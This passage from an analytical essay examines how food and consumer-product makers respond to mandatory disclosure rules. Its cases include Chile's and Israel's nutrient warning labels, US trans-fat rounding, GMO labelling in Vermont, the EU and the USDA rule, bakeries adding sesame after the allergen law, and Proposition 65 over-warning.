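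Larger firms were only slightly more likely than small ones to reformulate, a weaker effect than the simple cost comparison suggests. But they were better at choosing which products to change, and concentrated on those just over a limit and in categories where shoppers cared. Market concentration also rose more in categories with more reformulation, so the labels may have helped big companies at the expense of small ones.

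Few producers in either country responded by withdrawing products. Avishay-Rizi and Reshef found that new Israeli products were less likely to exceed the sugar and sodium limits, but saw no clear sign that companies dropped existing products that exceeded them. A company with a popular cookie would probably want to see how the label affected sales before withdrawing it.

### Trans fat and the half-gram zero

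The United States used a less conspicuous disclosure. From January 2006, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required manufacturers to state the amount of trans fat in the nutrition table on the pack. Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, and most of it in processed food came from partially hydrogenated oil, a vegetable oil treated to make it more solid. The rule required no octagon and set no official cutoff between good and bad products, but it created a cutoff in practice by telling manufacturers to round anything under half a gram per serving down to "0 g".

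Manufacturers aimed to get trans fat below half a gram per serving. In 2010 Dariush Mozaffarian, Michael Jacobson and Julie Greenstein examined 83 supermarket and restaurant foods whose makers had changed the recipe to reduce trans fat. About 95% of the supermarket foods had ended up below that level. Because the study included only reformulated foods, it shows how far manufacturers reduced trans fat but not how many did so.

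Rounding also let manufacturers keep using some partially hydrogenated oil. Clapp, Curtis and colleagues checked 4,340 top-selling packaged foods from 2012 and found the oil in 9% of them. Of those, 84% declared 0 grams of trans fat. Someone who eats five servings of crackers with 0.4 grams each takes in 2 grams of trans fat from a box labeled zero, close to the World Health Organization's recommended daily maximum. Chile and Israel measure per 100 grams, so a small serving size does not lower the measured amount there.

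The label still seems to have done a lot of good. Blood levels of trans fat in white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009, though that period also included New York City's restaurant ban and much bad publicity. Removing the remaining trans fat took a stronger measure than labeling. In 2015 the FDA ruled that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognized as safe, and most uses had to end by June 2018.

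### What went in instead

A manufacturer that removes something from a food usually has to replace it. Among the American supermarket foods that lost trans fat, about a third gained half a gram or more of saturated fat per serving. Still, the combined amount of the two fats fell in nine out of ten.

In Chile, producers often replaced sugar with a non-nutritive sweetener. *Changes in the Use of Non-nutritive Sweeteners* (Zancheta Ricardo, Corvalán and colleagues, 2021) followed 999 products from before the law to early 2017. Of the products that dropped below the sugar limit, 34.4% began using a sweetener such as sucralose or stevia, compared with 2.8% of the others. About two-thirds of the products that dropped below the limit did so without a new sweetener, although some already contained one and may have used more of it.

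The evidence conflicts on whether the law led cereal makers to use more artificial sweeteners. In *Do Nutrition Warning Labels on Food Products Help or Hurt?* (2022), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Alé-Chilet says that it did. Zancheta Ricardo and colleagues found sweeteners in 24.1% of their 54 cereals both before and after the law took effect. Their second check came only seven or eight months after that date, so later recipe changes may explain the difference.

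Replacing sugar with sweeteners leaves parents little choice in children's drinks and desserts. *Maternal consumption and perinatal exposure to non-nutritive sweeteners* reports that 98.8% of juice powders and 98.3% of flavoured milks on sale in Santiago contained at least one sweetener. According to the Global Food Research Program, the drinks Chileans bought after the law had less sugar but were just as sweet overall. Some nutritionists worry that children who get used to very sweet drinks may go on wanting sugary food. *Did the sweetness of beverages change* describes this concern and notes that manufacturers have every reason to keep the taste the same. It is unclear whether the swap is good for health, and Zancheta Ricardo and colleagues point out that the long-term safety of sweeteners is not established, especially for children. Counting the octagonal warning labels does not measure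 sweetener use or its possible effects. Mexico has since added a notice about sweeteners to its warning labels.

Nutrients can also rise while staying below their limits. The median Chilean breakfast cereal had 183 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams before the law and 275 in 2020, still under the limit of 400. The share of ready-to-eat meals above the saturated fat limit doubled, from 15% to 30%. Barahona and colleagues found few such trade-offs in reformulated products, so the rise in cereal sodium may come from new cereals rather than changed recipes.

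### Do small changes improve diets?

Producers seem to change their products modestly to escape a warning label. After Israel introduced its labels, the food people bought contained about 1.4 grams less sugar per 100 grams (roughly 10%) and about 3.5% less sodium. Saturated fat did not clearly change. Avishay-Rizi and Reshef treat these figures as suggestive because the labels affected every Israeli shopper and the data covered only purchases from the packaged food aisles.

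A recipe change can also lead some buyers to eat more sugar. Alé-Chilet and Moshary imagine Froot Loops going from 12 grams of sugar per serving to 9 and losing its label. A shopper who switches to it from Frosted Flakes, with 10 grams, eats less sugar, but one who switches from Cheerios, which they put at zero, eats more. In their estimates for Chile, reformulation lowered the calorie content of what people bought overall, so the reductions must have outweighed the increases.

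Body weight is a harder test of the law. *The impact of Chile's multipronged food labelling and advertising law* (Paraje, Valdés and colleagues, 2026) compared 321,597 children who started pre-kindergarten between 2012 and 2015. By the end of first grade, the later starters had lived under the law's first phase for up to 18 months, while the earlier ones had finished first grade before it began. After 18 months, girls were 2.85% less likely to be overweight or obese than they would otherwise have been, and boys were 2.40% less likely. The effect is small, given that about half of these children were overweight or obese to begin with.

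The result is also less certain than the sample size suggests. The data supported the parallel trends assumption for boys but were less convincing for girls, and the assumption could not be tested for children with 18 months of exposure. The study found no significant effect among children whose mothers had not finished high school.

### How much was the advertising ban?

Paraje and colleagues measured the combined effect of the labels and the law's other provisions, which were substantial. They cite estimates that children's exposure to marketing for labelled products fell by about 60% and that the availability of those products in public schools fell by nearly 80%. Either change could have made children thinner even if no one read the warning labels.

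There is good evidence that the label affects shoppers even without the advertising ban. Barahona and colleagues describe a study by Araya, Elberg and others, who noticed that labelled packs had reached different stores at different times before the law took effect. Where the labels appeared, demand fell for breakfast cereal but not for chocolate or cookies. The cereal survey also supports an effect of the label, because the cereals hit hardest were those that people had wrongly thought were low in calories. A label that corrects this mistake would explain that pattern, whereas an advertising ban has no obvious reason to affect those cereals most.

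For producers, it is harder to separate the effect of the warning labels from that of the advertising restrictions. Nestlé cut the sugar and calories in Chocapic, a top-selling chocolate cereal. Such a brand has a strong reason to want its television advertising back, perhaps as strong as its reason to remove the octagonal warning label. Nobody has measured how many Chilean companies would have changed their recipes if the law had only required labels.

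Israel provides the closest evidence on whether a label alone changes products, because its producers reformulated with no advertising restriction to escape. Israel's 14% isn't comparable to Chile's fall from 71% to 53%, since the Israeli figure counts products whose recipes changed within about a year, while the Chilean figures compare all products on sale over several years under different limits. A label alone is enough to make some producers change a product, but the Chilean numbers probably overstate the change a country should expect if it adopts only Chile's octagonal label.

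## What do producers do when the label is about how a product was made?

Companies facing a label about their production methods have mostly tried to avoid it, even when shoppers barely reacted. The best evidence comes from genetically modified food, the closest older parallel to AI-generated content. Many buyers dislike genetic modification, but the finished food often contains no trace of it. Almost all American sugar beets are genetically modified and sugarcane is not, yet refined sugar from the two plants is chemically identical. A manufacturer can therefore often avoid a genetic modification label by changing suppliers and keeping its recipe, whereas avoiding a sugar warning requires making a less sugary product.

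Manufacturers had reason to fear a label disclosing genetically modified ingredients. *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020) cites a 2018 survey in which 49% of Americans thought these ingredients made food worse for their health, up from 39% two years earlier. The National Academies of Sciences had reviewed more than 900 studies in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence of such a risk.

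### Four weeks in Vermont

In May 2014 Vermont passed the first American law requiring labels on genetically engineered food that did not depend on other states acting too. From 1 July 2016, packaged food with more than 0.9% genetically engineered ingredients by weight had to carry the words "produced using genetic engineering" or "partially produced using genetic engineering". Manufacturers risked a fine of $1,000 a day for each unlabelled product. To omit the label lawfully, a company needed sworn statements from its suppliers or certification from an outside body. A company unsure whether an ingredient such as cornstarch was genetically engineered therefore had to pay for proof or print the label.

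The law exempted restaurant meals, liquor, meat, poultry and dairy products. It also exempted foods whose only link to genetic engineering was an enzyme or other processing aid, such as those cheesemakers often use.

Food companies tried to stop Vermont's law before they decided what to print. Four trade associations sued the state, and in April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The industry also lobbied Congress for a bill that would have stopped states from requiring labels and created a voluntary national one. The House of Representatives passed it, but a last attempt failed in the Senate in March 2016. General Mills and Kellogg's were among the companies that spent the most fighting compulsory labels. Within days of the Senate vote, both announced that they would label their products nationwide, as did Mars, ConAgra and PepsiCo. Campbell's had made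 the same announcement in January.

Others chose to avoid labelling. Thomas and colleagues cite news reports that Price Chopper, a large grocery chain in Vermont, expected to lose 3,000 to 3,500 products because their makers would not ship unlabelled packs to the state. Some manufacturers sent distributors stickers to put on by hand. Nobody seems to have counted how many products actually disappeared, and the law didn't last long enough to show what companies would have done in the long run. Stores had six months to sell old stock, and on 29 July President Obama signed a federal law that overrode Vermont's.

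### Shoppers moved before the labels did

*GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, 2023) found that the compulsory GMO label had no effect on demand for breakfast cereal. The campaign for the law, however, led more shoppers to buy products with a voluntary label from the Non-GMO Project, a nonprofit that has certified food since 2010.

An earlier version of the study, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (2021), separates the two by comparing Vermont with a "synthetic Vermont", an estimate of what would have happened there without its law. The estimate is a weighted average of Maine counties whose cereal sales had followed the same pattern until Vermont's House approved the bill in May 2013. Maine had also passed a labelling law, but it would take effect only if neighbouring states passed similar ones, which few people expected. From May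 2013 to March 2016, when labels were not compulsory in Vermont's stores, certified cereals gained about 1.6 percentage points more market share in Vermont than in the synthetic version. That is a large gain for products that held around 4% of the market in the seven states that had debated such laws. Prices and the number of products on sale did not diverge between Vermont and the synthetic version, so they do not explain the gain.

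The researchers then studied the launch of 55 certified cereals across 9,590 American stores, using Google searches for "GMO" to measure public attention. New products did better where people searched more. The researchers attribute 36% of the take-up of these products to differences in awareness linked to legislation. As they acknowledge, searches also reflect existing tastes, so that percentage is best read as an upper estimate of the campaigns' effect.

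When the law took effect, the sales shares of modified and certified cereals did not change in Vermont. But the comparison with Maine could detect only an extra reaction among Vermonters, because cereal companies had started putting the label on packs everywhere in April 2016 and stores in Maine sold the same boxes. The label was also small, and companies did not advertise it. Still, Vermonters had just been through three years of debate about genetic modification, so if they ignored the label, shoppers elsewhere probably did too.

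Soup buyers may have reacted a little. *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling* (2022), the published version of the study by Thomas and colleagues, compared Vermont's stores with stores in other states and found that sales of labelled soup fell 5.9% during the month the law applied, while sales of certified non-GMO products rose 2.5%. Both changes reversed once the federal law took over, and sales of the labelled soup then rose 6%. The study suggests that attitudes to the technology had improved, though shoppers could just as easily have stopped noticing the label.

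These effects are small compared with what earlier research had led companies to expect. In surveys and laboratory experiments, people had offered to pay over 40% more on average for food without modified ingredients. But people can tell a researcher that without spending any money, and laboratories rarely offer the certified alternative that supermarkets do. By 2016, the people who cared most had probably switched to certified products, leaving few customers for the compulsory label to deter.

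### Thirteen percent off beet sugar

Manufacturers reacted much more strongly. Carter and Schaefer (2019), in *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling*, studied the sugar market, where companies buying ingredients for thousands of products could replace a genetically engineered ingredient with a non-engineered one without changing the taste.

Until 2016 food companies treated beet and cane sugar as the same commodity. From January 2008 to December 2015, their prices were never more than 2 cents a pound apart. In late 2015 and early 2016, Campbell's, ConAgra, General Mills, Hershey, Kellogg's and others announced that they would buy cane sugar, and several cited Vermont's law as the main reason. Cane then sold for up to 7.9 cents a pound more than beet, a premium of 27%.

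Carter and Schaefer dated the change by testing each month in the series as a possible break in the relationship between the prices. One test placed the break in July 2016, when Vermont's law took effect, and another placed it in May 2016. To estimate what sugar would have cost without labelling laws, they used the world price, which a law in Vermont could hardly affect. American prices had followed the world price before the break, so Carter and Schaefer projected that relationship forward and compared the result with actual prices. Beet sugar sold for about 13% less than the projection and cane for about 1% more. Over twelve months, beet processors lost roughly $400 million and cane refiners gained about $40 million.

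The figures reflect the whole national argument over labelling, because the federal law also dates from July 2016. Some companies also bought cane sugar to print "non-GMO" on the pack, which is a different motive from avoiding a compulsory label. The two motives would be hard to separate, since the legislation itself had made shoppers more interested in the voluntary label.

### Why companies moved when shoppers didn't

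Companies had to choose their sugar before anyone had seen how shoppers would respond to a mandatory label, so they based the decision on the loss they feared. Switching to cane cost little by comparison. Even at the widest gap between beet and cane prices, it would have added about 2.4 cents to the cost of a one-pound box of cereal that is 30% sugar. A manufacturer earning a dollar on each box would come out ahead by switching if it expected the label to drive away more than 2.4% of its customers. An executive who had read the surveys would have expected a much larger loss.

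Changing the sugar removes the label only if no other ingredient requires it. A chocolate maker may have little left to change once it has bought cane sugar, while a maker of corn flakes still has to change its corn. ConAgra, General Mills, Kellogg's and Campbell's all switched sugar and also announced labels, so they probably decided product by product.

This also means that the cereal study could only measure the effect of labels on products whose makers had accepted them. Companies may have changed the ingredients in the products that labels would have hurt most, so those products never carried one. That possibility and companies' overestimate of the reaction are two reasons the sugar study and the cereal study are compatible.

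Vermont has about 0.2% of the American population. Heinz, in a similar position in Israel, had kept its international ketchup recipe, but Carter and Schaefer explain why American companies could not ignore Vermont so easily. Most of them supply several states from one plant, and the manufacturer was liable if a retailer sent an unlabelled box to Vermont by mistake. Other states were also considering their own labels.

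The switch to cane outlasted the law that prompted it. The price gap remained in December 2017, the last month in the data, over a year after Vermont's law had ended and before the federal rule existed. Carter and Schaefer argue that the switch is hard to reverse, because going back to modified ingredients would look like a decline in quality and invite a campaign against the company, for what may be a small saving.

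### Did the label make people less hostile?

A compulsory label might even reduce the stigma that producers fear. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compares 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, collected before and after the labels appeared. It reports that the labels reduced opposition to genetically engineered food in Vermont by 19%.

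That headline figure comes from the more elaborate models. In the simplest model, opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, relative to the rest of the country. Allowing each place its own trend over time raises the estimate to 0.59. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels arrived, from 3.74 in March 2014 to 4.01 in March 2016, so a model with separate trends assumes it would have kept rising without them.

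The individual surveys show a less dramatic change. Opposition in Vermont dropped to 3.47 in November 2016, four months after the law took effect, but by March 2017 it was back to 3.72, almost the same as three years earlier. Much of the measured drop in opposition is a fall from an unusually high reading in March 2016, when the debate in Congress was most heated. The questions also differed. Interviewers asked Vermonters by telephone whether they supported or opposed genetically modified food, while people elsewhere were asked online whether it worried them as a health hazard. Given that difference, the method is valid only if answers to both questions would have changed in parallel without the law.

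Still, the surveys are good evidence that a plain label did not frighten people. The main argument against the label was that it would. In a Purdue University article by Wallheimer, Lusk suggests that people saw the label on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be fine. If so, a company that labels a popular product helps every other company that uses the same technology, including competitors that hide it, so no single company has much reason to go first.

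Lusk does not think the finding removes producers' incentive to avoid the label. In *Market Impacts of GMO Labeling*, a post on his website, he wrote that consumers would still want to avoid labeled products, and he described Carter and Schaefer's sugar result as proof that labels were having a real effect on markets. Opposition in Vermont remained well above the midpoint of the scale after the labels appeared, and a manufacturer loses money if a tenth of its customers leave, even if the average customer has become slightly less opposed.

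### Europe's missing products

In Europe, nearly all the companies that might have carried a label for genetically modified food chose to avoid it. Since 2004, the European Union has required labels on food made from genetically modified crops, even when no test could detect the modification in the finished product. Oil from modified soybeans therefore needs a label in France, and refining the oil does not remove the requirement.

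*What labelling policy for consumer choice?* (Gruère, Carter and Farzin, 2008) compares Europe's mandatory labels for genetically modified food with Canada's voluntary ones. Both systems gave shoppers very little additional choice, if any. In Europe, shoppers found almost no labelled products because manufacturers and supermarkets kept modified ingredients out. In Canada, modified ingredients stayed in ordinary food, and few products were labelled as free of them. The paper's model suggests that voluntary labels are more likely to leave both kinds of food on sale, although they tend to favour the modified kind.

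A law meant to give shoppers a choice may therefore have helped remove one of the options. Supermarkets have a particular reason to drop modified ingredients, because a chain's name is on hundreds of own-brand products and one unpopular ingredient can hurt the reputation of all of them. The decision is small for each chain, but when every chain makes it, shoppers who would happily buy the modified version at a lower price can't, and nobody gets used to seeing the label on a trusted brand.

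The label was not the only cause, and probably not the main one. From 1996 the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a clearly labelled purée of genetically modified tomatoes, which sold well at first. They dropped it in 1999, after newspapers and campaigners had turned against the technology. Other British retailers were removing modified ingredients from their own brands at about the same time, years before the 2004 rules. The purée's history suggests that a label alone doesn't force a product off the shelf, but that people who are hostile to the technology can use it to avoid the product.

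Modified crops remained in the part of Europe's food supply that the label did not cover. Meat, milk and eggs need no label when the animals ate modified feed, and European farmers import large quantities of modified soy to feed their livestock.

### The American compromise

The American food industry failed to stop compulsory labels, but it got a federal law that replaced Vermont's and led to USDA's bioengineered rule. The federal law was milder in several ways. Vermont had allowed only 0.9% modified ingredients without a label, while the federal rule allows up to 5% modified material in each ingredient if its presence is accidental or unavoidable. The rule exempts food from animals that ate modified feed, as Europe does. Three other features of the rule led to a lawsuit.

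Most Americans know the term "GMO", short for genetically modified organism, but manufacturers must use "bioengineered". Congress used that word in the law and let USDA choose a similar one, but the department kept to a single term to prevent confusion. The word is also narrower, covering only changes that conventional breeding could not have achieved and that do not occur in nature, so gene-edited crops may go unlabeled. CBAN, a Canadian group that campaigns on biotechnology, objects to both this gap and the unfamiliar word.

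Another was electronic disclosure, which let a manufacturer print a QR code beside "Scan here for more food information" and put the disclosure itself on a web page. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, which had led the lawsuit against Vermont, had launched its own QR-code scheme in December 2015, though that does not prove it wrote the clause. Congress allowed the codes but ordered USDA to study whether shoppers could use them. The study found the codes deficient, according to Mary Eichenberger of the National Agricultural Law Center. USDA kept them anyway and added an option that Congress had not listed, which let companies invite shoppers to text for the information.

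The exclusion for foods without detectable modified material was worth the most to producers. Besides refined corn oil, it exempted refined sugar and refined canola and soybean oils. According to CBAN, highly processed foods like these make up most of the genetically modified food in North America. A refiner does not have to test every batch if it has records of a validated refining process. A beet sugar producer could qualify at almost no cost without changing how it made sugar.

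When opponents challenged the exemption in court, trade groups for beet processors and beet growers joined the case on the government's side, along with the American Farm Bureau Federation. Beet processors had lost about $400 million in a year while manufacturers thought a label was coming. The exemption removed the legal reason to avoid beet sugar, though it could not force anyone to buy it again.

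The other side had commercial interests too. The plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit's *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025) included consumer and farming groups, but also food retailers and an organic trade coalition, whose sales benefit when a rival's product must carry an unpopular label. These interests do not make the plaintiffs' legal argument wrong.

An exemption of this kind may also mislead people more than having no rule. Yeh, Gómez and Kaiser (2019), in *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*, asked over 1,300 people to choose between strawberries, apples and potatoes with different labels. Once some produce carried a label for genetic modification, demand for the unlabelled produce rose significantly, and people might stop distinguishing it from produce labelled "Not-GM". Disclosure theory expects this sceptical reasoning from buyers, who draw conclusions from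 a missing label. The reasoning is sound for strawberries but not for exempt oil, which is unlabelled because it was refined, whatever seed it came from.

### The ruling and the rewrite

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case on 31 October 2025. The table shows how the ruling affected the three features.

| Feature | What the shopper gets | Ninth Circuit's decision | What follows |
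|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bioengineered" | A less familiar term than "GMO" | Lawful | No change |
| QR codes and text messages | Instructions for finding the disclosure | Unlawful, with time for companies to adjust | USDA planned to propose a new rule by spring 2027 |
| Exclusion of undetectable material | No disclosure on refined oil or sugar | Unlawful as written | It ends on 1 January 2028 |

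Congress defined a bioengineered food as one that "contains" modified genetic material. USDA excluded foods in which that material was undetectable, treating it as absent. The judges rejected this reading of "contains" because some tests detect smaller amounts than others, so a negative result from one test cannot establish that a food contains none.

Even so, producers may keep most of the exemption. The judges also held that another clause of the law lets USDA decide how much modified material a food must contain before producers must disclose it. The law firm Covington explains that USDA could use that clause to set a limit based on what tests can detect. Refined sugar and oil could then be exempt again, with a better legal justification.

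*USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes the government's brief to the district court, in which the government called the mistake "minor" and argued that USDA could adopt the same rule again. USDA told the court that it expected to propose a new definition in the summer of 2026 and finish it by the end of the year, to apply from January 2028. It asked for another year for electronic disclosure, until January 2029, partly to complete a new study of whether shoppers can use it.

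Zimmerman (2026) reports in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* that more processed foods could need the notice once the exclusion ends. Whether they will depends on the limit USDA chooses, so producers of beet sugar and soybean oil now have a strong reason to lobby for one just above what their refined products contain.

If USDA sets no such limit, many packaged foods would need the notice, because so many contain sweeteners or oils from modified crops. Manufacturers would face the same choice as in 2016, but they would now know that shoppers in Vermont hardly reacted, and a notice on most products would not single out any of them. Paying extra for cane sugar therefore looks less worthwhile than it did then, except for companies that want a voluntary "non-GMO" label anyway.

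## Can a producer satisfy the rule and defeat its purpose?

Makers of refined sugar and oil avoided the American bioengineered notice through an exclusion in the rule. Producers under other disclosure laws have followed the instructions and still left the public with less information, or fewer choices, than lawmakers intended. Bakeries have added an allergen to bread so that they could truthfully declare it. Manufacturers have printed cancer warnings on products that probably don't expose anyone to a carcinogen, and large companies have reported that they don't know where their metals come from. Factories have dropped out of a public pollution register while continuing to pollute.

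These laws had real benefits too, so the useful question in each case is how much of the response was genuine.

### Sesame in the bread

The FASTER Act of 2021 made sesame the ninth major allergen on the federal list, and American food companies have had to declare it since 1 January 2023. Before then, a manufacturer could put sesame in a spice blend and list only "spices". The declaration puts off a small group of shoppers, some of whom could die if they ate the product by mistake.

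Many bakeries make sesame buns and plain buns on the same equipment. The seeds are small and light and get into crevices. An industry representative compared the new duty to asking bakers to go to the beach and remove the sand, as Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, recount. A bakery could respond in three ways:

- It could keep making both kinds of bun, and clean or separate its lines well enough to keep sesame out of the plain ones.
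- It could stop using sesame altogether.
- It could put a little sesame in everything and declare it.

The bakery cannot rely on printing "may contain sesame" on the plain buns, because the FDA does not accept that voluntary warning as a substitute for keeping allergens out. Eric Dell, head of the American Bakers Association, told Congress that the FDA typically expects a recall when it finds traces of an allergen, even in a product with that warning. If the bakery adds sesame as an ingredient and lists it on the label, the sesame is not grounds for a recall.

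A bakery that adds sesame to its buns loses few customers. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.23% of consumers are allergic to sesame, and the usually quoted figure of 1.6 million people is about 0.5% of the population. Suppose a bakery sells $10 million of plain buns a year at a 20% profit margin. If every allergic person's household of three stops buying them, the bakery loses 0.7% to 1.5% of its sales, or $14,000 to $30,000 in profit. A separate production line would cost far more, and a single recall might too.

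A bakery that adds sesame is over-disclosing, but it also changes the recipe to make the label true. This reformulation goes in the wrong direction, because it adds an allergen instead of removing one.

Olive Garden and Chick-fil-A were among the restaurant chains that announced they would add sesame. The packaged-food rules mostly don't apply to restaurants, but Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues suggest that the chains' suppliers may have been selling the same bread to grocery stores.

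The change was easy for customers to miss. In NPR's *A sesame allergy law has made it harder to avoid the seed*, Priscilla Hernandez, whose son is allergic to sesame, says a bagel shop began putting sesame flour in his favourite egg bagel. She found out from the company's website, and points out that nobody can see or smell the flour.

### How many products gained sesame

Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues made the first systematic count of products that gained or lost sesame, using a USDA database that records successive ingredient lists for products accounting for about 85% of American food and drink sales. They found that 240 products gained sesame and 182 lost it between 2017 and October 2024. Manufacturers made 59% of the additions and half of the removals in 2023, the year the law took effect. Breads and buns accounted for nearly 70% of the additions.

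Manufacturers also change recipes for ordinary reasons, so the law did not cause all 240 additions. But about 48 products gained sesame flour, and only about two lost it. A pinch of sesame flour barely affects a loaf's taste or appearance, so it is hard to see why a baker would add it except to justify declaring sesame.

More than 95% of the products that ever contained sesame contained it throughout, so for most of them the law simply required a clearer label, as intended, and probably helped people. Nobody has calculated the share of formerly safe bread that became unsafe, which is the number that matters to an allergic shopper. Many of the 240 products that added sesame were national or store brands, so their share of sales may be much larger than the count suggests. The count also leaves out restaurants and new products that contained sesame from the start.

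Bakers were right that the risk of recalls had grown. Between January 2012 and September 2024 the FDA recorded 115 sesame recalls, 46% of them in 2023. Recalls were still occurring in October 2026, when the supermarket chain WinCo Foods recalled its hoagie rolls, according to FDA's *WinCo Foods LLC Issues Allergy Alert on Undeclared Sesame in Hoagie Rolls* (2026).

### The petition and the FDA's answer

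In January 2023 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, petitioned the FDA to stop companies from adding an allergen when they identified a risk of cross-contact. Members of Congress also pressured the bakers. In a May 2023 release from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2023), the charity Food Allergy Research & Education accused the bakers of defying the spirit of the Act.

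The FDA refused the petition in July 2023, because a company complies with the law if it adds sesame and lists it on the label. FDA commissioner Califf (2023) wrote in *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages* that some manufacturers had set aside sesame-free factories or equipment, while others were adding sesame, "an outcome we do not support". CSPI's president called the practice "lazy and cynical" in Healio's *Advocacy groups disappointed in FDA sesame allergen decision*.

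CSPI won one point when the FDA agreed to tell manufacturers that they could not list sesame as an ingredient if they had not added any. In June 2024, the FDA enforced this with a warning letter to Bimbo Bakeries USA, which calls itself the country's largest commercial baker. *Bimbo Bakeries USA, Inc* (FDA, 2024) identifies four Sara Lee breads whose labels declared sesame seeds that were not in the recipe. The label of a fifth bread, sold under the Brownberry brand, declared walnuts, almonds and hazelnuts that were not in it.

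Bimbo corrected the nut labels and refused to change the sesame ones. It explained that some of its plants use sesame in a given bread and others don't, but that it sells all the loaves in the same packaging. The company wrote that this labeling was "the most protective" approach for allergic customers, according to ABC News' *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back on FDA sesame*. The label does protect shoppers who avoid every loaf that carries it, but those who learn that it is sometimes false may start eating the labeled bread.

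A company that declares sesame without using it breaks the law, even though its bread is safer for allergic people than a competitor's bread that contains sesame. Bimbo could therefore have fixed its violation by adding sesame to the bread.

### The missing threshold

The bakers propose a threshold. If the FDA named a trace amount of sesame too small to harm most allergic people, a bakery could clean its lines to that standard and sell plain buns without declaring sesame. Dell says that companies would then probably have no need to add sesame. The advocacy group Food Allergy Research & Education also told NPR that a threshold was one option that could end the practice.

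An allergen threshold would not protect everyone, since some people react to smaller amounts than others. Australia's food industry already uses one, set according to how little of an allergen causes a reaction in the most sensitive people. The FDA held three days of meetings on the idea in February 2026. *FDA's Allergen Agenda Is Expanding* (Lewis and Starr, 2026) reports that participants broadly supported thresholds and that several cited sesame as a cautionary example. As of July 2026, the FDA had not set any thresholds.

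### Cancer warnings on washing machines

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, uses thresholds, but producers still over-disclose. A business must warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. It doesn't have to warn them if the exposure is below a safe level, but it has to prove that. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens and groups who sue over a missing warning keep a quarter of any penalty. The Act has no comparable penalty for unnecessary warnings.

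Until recently the warning itself cost almost nothing. From 2016, the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the state agency that runs the scheme, let businesses print a short version that did not have to name a chemical. It consisted of "WARNING", then "Cancer" or "Reproductive Harm", and a web address. The agency meant it for small packages, but businesses put it on washing machines, refrigerators and stoves.

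OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) describes companies using the short warning "prophylactically", to avoid lawsuits over exposures that do not or cannot happen. Sometimes the chemical is present but sealed inside a motor that no customer will touch. One consumer who phoned a pet-bed company reported that an office manager said nothing in the bed could cause cancer, but wrongly claimed that the company had to put the warning on everything.

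Between 2019 and 2023, the agency wrote to 40 businesses to ask which exposures their warnings were for. Thirty-three were using the short form. Most did not identify an exposure that was likely to need a warning. This is the best available evidence of over-warning, but OEHHA chose whom to ask and some businesses never replied, so the letters can't show what share of all California's warnings are unnecessary.

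Buyers often learn very little from a Proposition 65 warning. In April 2023 OEHHA received 440 public inquiries about the warnings, and 79% of them were about a specific product. Two-thirds of those concerned a warning with no chemical name. A shop worker told the agency that customers are either "numb to the warning labels" or frustrated that nobody can explain them.

From 1 January 2028, the short form must name at least one chemical for each kind of harm, according to the National Law Review. OEHHA expects that some businesses forced to name a chemical will discover that they have nothing to warn about. I expect this to work best for companies that have never checked. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might still name a common chemical without testing for it. Products made before the deadline can carry the old warning for as long as they are on sale.

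### The chemicals that companies removed

Judging Proposition 65 by its least useful labels would miss much of its effect, because some companies responded by removing the chemical.

Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports on interviews that Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues conducted with 32 people at large manufacturers and retailers. Of those interviewed, 78% said California's law had prompted companies to reformulate. Among manufacturers, 81% used the state's list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63% said the law also changed what they sold outside California. Interviewees repeatedly said that companies would rather remove a chemical than print that their product contains something that causes cancer.

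These are percentages of a small group, and they do not mean that 78% of products changed. The companies spoke anonymously, which gave them less reason to boast, but people who agree to discuss chemical safety may come from firms that take it seriously. According to Scientific American, the sample included leading "green" cleaning brands as well as top-selling ones.

Measurements of chemicals in people's bodies show a similar pattern. In Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S*, lead author Kristin Knox says that exposure to specific listed chemicals fell both in California and across the country, "driven in part" by Proposition 65. We would expect a national decline if companies reformulate a product once and sell it everywhere. But if other states receive the same reformulated products, they can't serve as a comparison group, and researchers can't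 easily separate the effect of California's law from that of federal rules, bad publicity or a general shift in manufacturing.

As with sugar and sweeteners, a company can satisfy the rule by swapping a listed chemical for an unlisted one with similar effects, and its customers may be no safer. Knox's study found that levels of bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics, fell after California listed it, while levels of its close relative bisphenol S rose. California added bisphenol S to its list in December 2023.

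The most likely reason the same law produces both careful reformulation and thoughtless warnings is that a label hurts sales of some products more than others. A shopper who sees "Cancer" on one of six bottles of shampoo can easily pick another, so the shampoo maker has a lot to lose. Few people will reject a refrigerator because of a sticker that half the appliances in the shop carry, so its maker can use the sticker and save the cost of testing. Each unneeded sticker makes the next one less alarming, which could eventually weaken the pressure on the shampoo maker too, though Ohayon's interviews suggest that it had not done so by 2025.

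### Minerals from somewhere

Over-warning tells the buyer too much. American companies that use certain metals have more often told their readers that they don't know.

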